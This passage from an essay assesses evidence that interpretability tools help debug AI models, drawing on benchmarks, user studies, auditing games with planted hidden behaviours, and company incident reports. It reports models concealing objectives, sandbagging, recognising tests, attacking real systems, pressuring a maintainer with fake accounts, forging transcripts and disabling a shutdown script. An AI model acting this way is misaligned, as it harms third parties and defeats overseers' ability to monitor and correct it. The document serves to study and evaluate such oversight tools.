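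A model that answers multiple-choice questions has to keep track of which option is right. Suppose a researcher uses a method to identify directions in the activations that may store this. The researcher runs the model on two questions, one with the answer B and one with D, and copies the values along those directions from the second run into the first. If they do store the right option, the model should now choose D for the first question. The method's score is how often such swaps have the predicted effect.

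Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than the model's ordinary neurons. According to the summary of the results in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), the features did worse than attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect on the output, and worse than a supervised search for the right directions, the technique that led to LoReFT. This supports the view that current sparse autoencoders, though not necessarily ideal ones, often miss the concepts a model uses.

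MIB mostly compares interpretability methods with one another, so it can't show that an engineer would benefit from a correct explanation. But if a method scored well on MIB and still lost to simple baselines in practice, its users could rule out poor explanations as the cause.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data, because, unlike probes, they don't depend on someone choosing a property in advance. One of the features that best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the probes, so sparse autoencoders contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed them. The researchers acknowledge that this "slightly stacks the deck against" sparse autoencoders,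 and doubt that they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes and then matched them with simpler tools. In a dataset of human and AI writing, one feature led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They later ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. Using a feature for ungrammatical text, they discovered that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, and they then found such errors with logistic regression too.

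However, the researchers knew what they were looking for when they tried the simpler method. Their result shows that an ordinary probe contains the necessary information, but not that anybody would have examined it the right way without the hint. A fairer test would give different people different tools and a dataset whose flaws none of them knew.

Discovery also has some simple baselines. Engineers can read a sample of the data, sort it into clusters, or ask a language model to describe how two sets of texts differ. One contributor to the DeepMind discussion is unsure whether sparse autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than such methods, some of which need no access to the model's internals and no expensive training. Semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good alternative in one auditing game.

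Marks expects interpretability to be more useful when an engineer knows that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't but has no data that separates this unwanted cue from the intended one. In his group's example, a model had to guess people's professions from their biographies, but profession and gender were correlated in its training data. Researchers read the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and switched off those related to gender. This removed the bias without any examples labelled by gender, which a probe for gender would have needed.

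But deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that the argument holds where no such shortcut exists. His harder case is a model whose answers reflect people's beliefs instead of its own. Deleting words would not help there, and the two kinds of answer may look identical in all the data anyone can collect. Another contributor doubts that this will happen often if engineers put as much effort into collecting data as they would into interpretability.

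### Does a probe's success count?

Linear probes performed very well in these tests. In AxBench they detected concepts with an AUC of 0.940, slightly above the 0.929 scored by a language model that Wu and colleagues prompted to do the same job. A probe also needs much less compute, because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed, while the prompting approach has to run a second model on the text. The concepts in AxBench may be unusually easy to detect, since a classifier that just counts words scored 0.914. DeepMind's disguised requests were a harder test, and Smith and colleagues concluded that probes could already monitor advanced models with little compute. Some companies have since adopted probes for this purpose.

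Defenders of interpretability research would like to claim this as a success, but Marks thinks they shouldn't if the probe serves only as a classifier and nobody examines the direction it found. He counts such a probe as a baseline that interpretability has to beat. This fits the definition Mosbach and colleagues use, since an engineer who installs a probe to block harmful requests may understand the model no better than before.

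The history is more favourable to the field. Guillaume Alain's 2016 paper, which Kantamneni and colleagues cite for the method, presents linear probes as a way to understand a network's intermediate layers, and interpretability researchers developed them further. But engineers had already been training simple classifiers on the activations of image models to reuse those models for new tasks, and someone would probably have tried the same on language models anyway to detect harmful requests. The field deserves credit for showing how much information a simple probe can extract from a language model's intermediate layers, but less for the idea of training a classifier on them.

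The same probe can also serve as both a baseline and an interpretability tool within a single study. Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression as the baseline for telling human writing from AI writing. They also ran it over other texts to see what it responded to, which revealed a flaw in their dataset. By Marks's rule, this second use was interpretability.

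## Experiments in which people or AI agents use explanations

An explanation changes a system only if somebody draws the right conclusion from it and acts, whereas a probe can block harmful requests without anyone looking at it. Researchers can measure an explanation's effect by giving it to some people or AI agents, withholding it from others, and comparing what they do. If they choose the recipients at random, they can attribute any difference too large to be luck to the explanation, which they couldn't do with citation counts or surveys. But because the researchers supply the explanation, the result doesn't show whether anyone would choose to use it at work.

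### Finding false cues in training data

Researchers can't judge whether an explanation reveals a fault unless they know what the fault is, and with an ordinary model they rarely do. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls this the ground-truth problem. Researchers usually solve it by planting a fault themselves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several bugs in image models. In one test, they trained a model on birds that all appeared against the sky and dogs that all appeared in a bamboo forest. The model learned to rely on the backgrounds, and it answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo in 97% of pictures that contained no animal. The researchers tried 15 methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision, and most correctly highlighted the background. The same methods were little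 use for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the highlighted pixels for a mislabelled picture looked much like those from a model that had learned the right label.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. A sound model got a median rating of 3 or 4, depending on the type of map, and a model that relied on false cues got 2 or 3. Most testers noticed that the maps for the model relying on false cues highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some would still have recommended it. They rejected models with mislabelled training data or scrambled weights more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. So the testers were least certain about reliance on false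 cues, the fault for which they most needed the maps because the predictions don't reveal it.

Everyone in that study saw maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a comparison group that saw only predictions, and increased the number of participants to 200. They also told a random half or so about possible false cues and left the rest to find out for themselves. Participants again rated dog-breed models from 1 ("definitely not" fit for use) to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

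| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. The median ratings suggest that the methods did slightly better than that. Even without a warning, people who saw highlighted pixels or concepts rated the flawed model one point lower than the comparison group did, and rated the sound model no lower, so the explanations apparently made them doubt the flawed model somewhat. But their median rating for it was 3, the middle of the scale, and a tester who is merely unsure may not stop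 a release.

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it can only confirm a suspicion somebody already has. The retailer's engineers already have a suspicion about refunds. If their model also relied on review length, and nobody had thought of that, these results give little reason to expect that an explanation would have alerted them.

Highlighted pixels can also mislead people who know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to pictures and ran a sound dog-breed model on them, which ignored the tag. The maps of highlighted pixels still looked much like those expected from a model that relied on the tag, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted might spend weeks correcting a fault that didn't exist.

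Results are better for some faults. Kaur and colleagues had planted errors in a dataset about incomes, but all of their data scientists had an explanation tool. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a follow-up on one of those errors, missing values, with a comparison group that saw only the model's predictions. Participants who used SHAP, or a model whose prediction is a simple sum of one curve per input, consistently did better than that group. Those who used LIME did not do as well, although LIME is supposed to do much the same job as SHAP. Researchers therefore have to test each method separately on each kind of fault to learn how useful it is for debugging.

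### Explanations attached to advice

Many more experiments study people who receive advice from a model and decide whether to follow it. These experiments are less direct evidence about engineering, but they show how carefully people read explanations.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people recruited online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they either got no explanation or were shown how important each fact about the student was, using highlighting, a bar chart or text. Some explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who could have noticed it did not follow it.

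Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their own to 72.3% after seeing the AI's advice. But the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so they would have done about as well by always accepting its answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Participants without experience of AI who read text explanations switched 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong, which suggests that the text persuaded them but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

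Overall, participants were also more likely to switch with text or bar-chart explanations than with no explanation. But the text and chart groups took part in a later round, which used a real statistical model instead of the scripted answers shown to the first groups. Some of the difference may come from that change. Spillner and colleagues present the whole analysis as exploratory because they designed the study to answer other questions.

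People spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with their first choice. This result still matters for debugging because a model that relies on a false cue usually gives the right answer on familiar data, as the dog-and-bird model did. People may therefore skip the explanation when it would expose the problem. Engineers looking for a bug have more reason to read closely than participants paid to complete 15 cases, but they also have to decide which cases to examine.

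*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the experiments in 27 articles on classification tasks. In studies that compared AI advice with and without explanations, which had 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The gains did not differ significantly between explanations that showed important inputs, similar examples, or changes that would have altered the AI's answer.

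### Understanding without a decision

In some user studies, the participants never use what they have learned. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students used an interface that displays circuits and other analyses of a language model's internals, rated its clarity, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. They liked the circuit page better than the one on the importance of words, which is useful to the interface's designers but doesn't show that the students could have repaired the model. A 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues, found that neither users' opinions nor their results on simplified tasks predicted how well they made actual decisions.

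Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have a tool that shows people how their instructions affect a personalised chatbot's traits while they can still change those instructions, according to MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026). The researchers find a direction in the activations for a trait such as sycophancy, measure how far the user's instructions move the activations along it, and display the result as a chart before the first conversation. Users overestimated their chatbots' good traits and underestimated harmful ones. This shows that they need a forecast, but a fair test of the tool would compare the final instructions of people who had the chart with those of people who could only try out a few messages.

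Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people can understand, then use them to choose a label. In six sessions described in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students marked the concepts they considered false cues, for removal before retraining. Engineers face the same decision. Such an experiment can measure the accuracy of the repaired model, which is much closer to engineering practice than a rating of clarity. Six sessions are too few to estimate how often people would choose the right concepts.

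Explanations may also lead developers to make the wrong changes. Researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt registered a trial, *No, this is not how it’s supposed to be*, on how explanations affect model development. A developer who sees an odd-looking pattern might remove it even though it is real and improves predictions. An explanation could therefore change engineering practice and make the product worse, so a trial has to measure the model's quality as well as whether developers changed it.

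### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In the chess study by Schut and colleagues, grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero instead of correcting it. The researchers represented these concepts as directions in the model's activations. Orgad and colleagues list the study as an example of both high concreteness and high validation because human players could learn the concepts.

Better scores after studying a concept are not enough to show that players learned it. Players may improve because they have warmed up, become used to the type of puzzle, or copied strong moves without understanding them. To separate these causes, some players would have to study AlphaZero's concepts while others of equal strength spent the same time on AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, and both groups would then have to solve new puzzles. If only the first group improved on puzzles that involve the concept,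 studying the concept would explain the improvement.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it, deciding for themselves what to examine. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game that Sam Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The hidden flaw was an objective to "reward hack", meaning to get high scores in training in ways that the designers did not intend. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective, so that investigators could not find it just by asking. Three of the four investigating teams found it.

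That is an encouraging result for auditing, but it is weak evidence about interpretability. Even if all four teams had the same chance of success, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The count also doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoder helped and how much access to the training data did. Someone who can search the training data may find texts that describe the flaw without looking inside the model. Separating the two effects would take at least four kinds of team: one with the sparse autoencoder, one with the data, one with both and one with neither. Each kind would need many teams, and people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

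Another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, used models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' behaviour alone was not enough to identify them. This fits Amodei's argument that tests of behaviour can miss deception, but it doesn't show that access to the internals would have been enough.

### AI agents as auditors

In 2025, Bricken and colleagues solved the shortage of players by having AI agents audit the model from the Marks game. *AuditBench* extends this to 56 models. The agents audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

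Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies flatter every user, for example, while others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised examples of confessions.

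The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write the target's standing instructions, and in most audits it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The best tools did not use the target's internals. One gave the target the beginning of a text to continue, without the usual conversation format, and raised success to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third had it continue an answer whose first words were fixed (51.6%). In all three, a second AI model wrote many varied inputs and returned the results together. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these techniques were no better than chat.

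The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Their average effect, in percentage points compared with chat alone, depended on how the target had learned its behaviour:

| What the target learned from | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
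|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

These differences almost cancel out. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the average a lot, cutting the agent's success to 22.3%. The other four tools averaged about three points better than chat alone. Leaving out the worst tool after seeing the results biases this figure upward, but it is still far below the gains from the best tools that don't use the target's internals.

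Internal analysis looks better in individual cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits of a document-trained model. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits. The autoencoder clearly caused this improvement, but activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the tools that don't use the model's internals led to 15 each. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools, so the tools may do less well on a model that nobody tuned them for.

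The same concern applies to the table. All 12 development models had the weaker training against confession, and internal tools helped only on models with that weaker training. Stronger training may hide a behaviour from these tools, or the tools may just suit the kind of model the researchers adjusted them on.

### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools didn't help the agent even though their output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and it is one of their main findings. They checked for such clues while developing a tool because full audits of every version would have taken too long.

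In some cases the agent ignored the tool. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. In other cases the tool distracted the agent from more useful work. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in many conversations, also distracted agents. Those that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them.

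The agent could also see the right clue but miss its meaning. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. To use the clue, it needed to suspect cheating and give the model an impossible problem.

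This gap limits what benchmarks can show about practical value. A tool might score very well at finding relevant features without helping engineers find the fault. A useful tool might also have a low success rate because the investigator using it is weak. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Repeating the audits with a stronger agent would show how much of the failure was due to Haiku. But stronger agents would probably also use chat more effectively, so the advantage of internal tools could shrink even as agents learned to use them.

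### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the target had learned its behaviour from documents, probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will produce similar ones when completing text. A flaw that arose by accident would come with no such documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

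Narrow training may give internal tools a similar advantage. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on one narrow subject leaves clear traces in its activations. An agent that compared activations before and after the training identified the subject much more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. This comparison is useful for checking what narrow fine-tuning did. But a concerning behaviour that develops over months of varied training may leave more diffuse traces, and developers may not have a clean earlier version to compare against.

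Some planted flaws resemble natural ones. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues trained face-recognition models on data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned people appeared only from the front. Real datasets can easily have this imbalance by accident. Forty people then compared highlighted pixels from these models and from a fair one. An experiment like this still tells participants that a model might be biased, and the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues showed that this can affect how they judge it.

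*AuditBench* gives its agents an even stronger hint, because they know every target has a hidden behaviour. Engineers who check a model before release don't know whether there is anything to find. An auditor that always makes ten guesses would report ten false problems in a sound model, and a company would have to investigate each one. To measure these false alarms, researchers would need to include unmodified models among the targets and let the auditor report that it had found nothing.

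Experiments could also use flaws that arose naturally and were discovered later. For example, auditors who hadn't heard about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could examine it, some with access to its internals and some without. Such cases are rare, and OpenAI would have to provide the access. An AI auditor trained after the episode may also have information about it from its training data.

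## Use inside AI companies

The companies that train the largest models have two things that most auditing experiments lack: faults that nobody planted, and the power to change the model once someone has explained a fault. The drawback is that nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. "We used interpretability" could mean that a researcher looked at a few features one afternoon, or that engineers retrained the model. It helps to grade each claim by how far the result travelled:

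| Step | What happened | The same step at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run | Someone applied the method to a real model | A researcher trains a probe on the review model |
| 2. Published | Outsiders can read the result and judge it | The retailer posts the probe's error rates |
| 3. Informed a decision | People used the result when choosing what to do | A manager consults it before approving the model |
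| 4. Changed the system | The data, training, weights or monitoring changed as a result | Engineers retrain the later layers |

A result can skip a step, since a company may install a probe without publishing anything about it. Step three is the easiest to overstate. If a release committee receives a long assessment with two pages on activations, those pages have informed its decision in some sense, even if every member would have voted the same way without them. Even step four doesn't show that the research caused the change, because the engineers might have made the same change for another reason.

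### Probes on live traffic

Activation probes have reached step four at Google and Anthropic. Both companies use them to detect dangerous requests to their chatbots, mainly because probes cost much less to run than a second language model.

János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that their research had informed the misuse probes running in public versions of Gemini. They tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and one of the main difficulties was that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Suppose a probe gives each word of a harmful passage a score of 5, gives every other word 0, and takes the average. A 200-word harmful passage produces an average of 1 in a text of 1,000 words, but only 0.01 in a text of 100,000 words, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Using the highest scores instead of the average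 avoids this, although a longer text also has more harmless words that might score high by accident. The researchers found that a design of this kind helped with long texts, but that probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes.

Probes work best in combination with a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the probe catches 95 of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier then has to process only the roughly 10,100 flagged conversations, about 1% of the traffic. If it also catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, the system raises about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. The probe alone would raise about 10,000 false alarms, but it would miss five harmful conversations instead of about ten.

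Anthropic's version also combines probes with separate classifiers. Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2026 that the system needed 40 times less computation than a classifier that read every exchange in full, and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic. The saving comes from both the probes and the two-stage arrangement. The refusal rate doesn't measure missed attacks, which Anthropic estimated separately by having people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break the defence.

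The research behind these tools reached a product quickly. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than ordinary probes. Ten months later, some of the same people reported that the company had deployed probes, the baseline in that comparison. By Marks's rule, though, a probe that serves only as a classifier isn't interpretability. These deployments are strong evidence that access to activations is useful, but much weaker evidence that anyone needs to understand the activations.

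One use outside the large laboratories is a partial exception to the pattern of sparse autoencoders performing worse than simpler probes. The Japanese internet company Rakuten worked with Goodfire on classifiers that detect personal information in messages to its AI agent, and put them into production. Nguyen and colleagues found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did better than the alternatives overall, but worse when the data was only in English. This use is also step four.

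### Testing a model that recognises tests

In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the model misbehaved in none of them. According to Nanda, the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. The perfect score might therefore show only that it behaves well in tests.

The researchers made a steering vector by taking the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and subtracting its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simply subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's, although they were supposed to find cleaner directions for abstract concepts such as being in a test.

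The 8% has two possible explanations. Removing the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Alternatively, *v* may include something related to bad behaviour, in which case removing it caused the misconduct. DeepMind's team, which admires this work, raises the second explanation but doubts it.

Models also don't necessarily behave worse when they stop suspecting a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which broadly means reasoning about what a test is designed to detect. These models respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and thinks it depends partly on what the model takes the test to measure. The 8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with customers.

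An alternative to steering is to make the tests more realistic, as Anthropic later did with Petri, its program for automated behavioural audits. Realism is hard to maintain, though, because models can recognise text written by other models, and OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. It would be useful to compare steering directly with more realistic tests at equal cost.

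This case belongs at step three because the analysis was part of the pre-release assessment and affected how far Anthropic could trust its own scores. Anthropic released the model anyway, so the analysis may have changed its confidence more than its actions.

### Activations translated into words

Sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams still need an expert to interpret them, a problem that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as the motivation for a newer tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. They trained one to turn an activation into a written description, and the other to recover the activation from that description:

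h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation ĥ is close to the original *h*. If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the activation's information. For example, the descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the description of an activation reads "an annoyed customer from Leeds wants a refund", but the customer is from Hull. If the second copy has learned to ignore place names, the training doesn't penalize the mistake. The training doesn't require readable descriptions either, but the descriptions were readable, and they became more informative during training in all three models tested.

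Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and uncovered cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was aware of being tested, though it never mentioned this in its written output. Because the tool's descriptions can be wrong, the researchers checked these cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt.

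This is a better argument than most for looking inside models, because reading the transcript more carefully won't reveal a suspicion the model never mentioned. It falls somewhere between steps two and three. The tool contributed to a real audit, but a diagnosis helps engineers only if it leads them to change the training or the release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tool with baselines on a model with a planted flaw. Agents with the tool did better, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which had been a major advantage for investigators in the earlier auditing game.

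Internal analysis has become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, covers enough techniques to serve as a syllabus. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* loosely follows someone else's list of techniques, which follows the card. This range of techniques is evidence for steps one and two. Evidence for the later steps would have to show which release or training decision depended on each analysis, and a long list of methods makes that harder to see.

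### OpenAI's misaligned personas

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. They found several features that act like personas, including a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled the effect. Steering the model with this feature could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour, and the feature's activity helped predict which models would misbehave.

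Retraining on a few hundred examples of good answers was enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. A developer who noticed the bad behaviour would probably have tried this without knowing about the persona feature. The feature could be more valuable as an early warning, if it becomes active before behavioural tests detect a problem.

The work is at step two. OpenAI's later account of how it measures alignment lists three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three rely on what models do and write. During training, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and uses the results to investigate causes and decide how to proceed. It could track a persona feature alongside these flags, and if the feature gave useful warnings before the flags did, that would be good evidence for step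 three.

### After an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected a supposedly offline test environment to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which its first search had missed. The company then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No method based on activations could practically have replaced it, because the models would have had to be rerun on hundreds of millions of old conversations.

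Much of the evidence about why the models did it also came from text. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine while trying to complete an exercise. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, only 1% of the blocks of written reasoning considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise. The other 21% accepted that the machine was real but still treated it as a legitimate target for the exercise.

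A separate incident shows the limits of such evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

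For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning could therefore be a mistake about the situation or an excuse, and the transcript alone can't show which. The difference matters to engineers because a mistaken model needs better information, while one that makes excuses needs different training. If a probe could reliably distinguish real targets from simulated ones in other tasks, researchers could apply it to the moments just before the attack.

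Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, makes the same case for his team at Anthropic. He writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and cites both of the company's assessments as work his team has invested in heavily. He describes their purpose as finding causes and explaining them to the public. The assessments therefore remain at step two until someone connects a cause they identified to a change in training.

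The best-documented responses to these incidents came before either assessment. By 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. AISI improved its sandboxing and monitoring. Early results from the interpretability team may have influenced Anthropic's response, but disconnecting a model from the internet does not require understanding its activations.

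OpenAI had a similar opportunity in July, when a swarm of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's own 51 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. A word search on a personal blog is modest evidence, but METR also reported that neither it nor OpenAI's researchers could query the main model involved.

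Henry argues that investigators needed to see inside the model because its own account was unreliable. The agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a good reason to want independent evidence. But OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. If so, a simpler tool would have been enough to prevent the incident, and internal analysis would mainly have helped to explain it.

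### Why two teams changed course

Two leading company teams have now moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. How a team spends its time is often better evidence than what its members say in a survey, because changing direction is difficult and embarrassing.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda gives two main reasons. First, models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests. Second, the team had learned from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, it measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. Nanda thinks he learned little in those months because nobody knew how much accuracy was needed or what it would be good for. The team learned much more once it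 tried to use the autoencoders for something.

The team now works with proxy tasks. Researchers choose a distant goal, such as making future models unable to detect that they are being tested, and then look for a task on current models that should track progress towards it, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They still explore out of curiosity, but aim to check after about two weeks whether an exploration has produced anything that helps with an objective task.

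The team also tries the simplest methods first, and sometimes needs nothing else. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The investigation was useful, but anyone who could chat with the model could have done it.

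Anthropic's interpretability team announced its change of focus on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it continues some basic science.

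His reasons are mostly about demand. Safety teams need to explain incidents, catch misbehaviour as it happens, and predict how training will affect a model. They can also trust a model's written reasoning less, because a monitor learns less from it when the model can work out more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

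These two decisions shouldn't count as independent observations. DeepMind's team used Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its leading example and thanked Lindsey, among others, for comments on its announcement. People who read each other's drafts tend to change their minds together, so the same conclusion from a team with no such contact would be stronger evidence.

### Whether proxy tasks stay useful

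A proxy task can stop measuring progress towards the goal once researchers optimise for it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people carefully.

A less obvious problem could arise in the Sonnet 4.5 case if researchers tried ten steering vectors and kept the one that produced the most misaligned behaviour. If some of the vectors cause misbehaviour instead of revealing it, this procedure will tend to select one of those. Each round of selection would then find more misbehaviour but make the estimate of the model's real behaviour less accurate. To guard against this, the researchers would need a second measure, such as whether the steered model also misbehaves in situations unrelated to tests.

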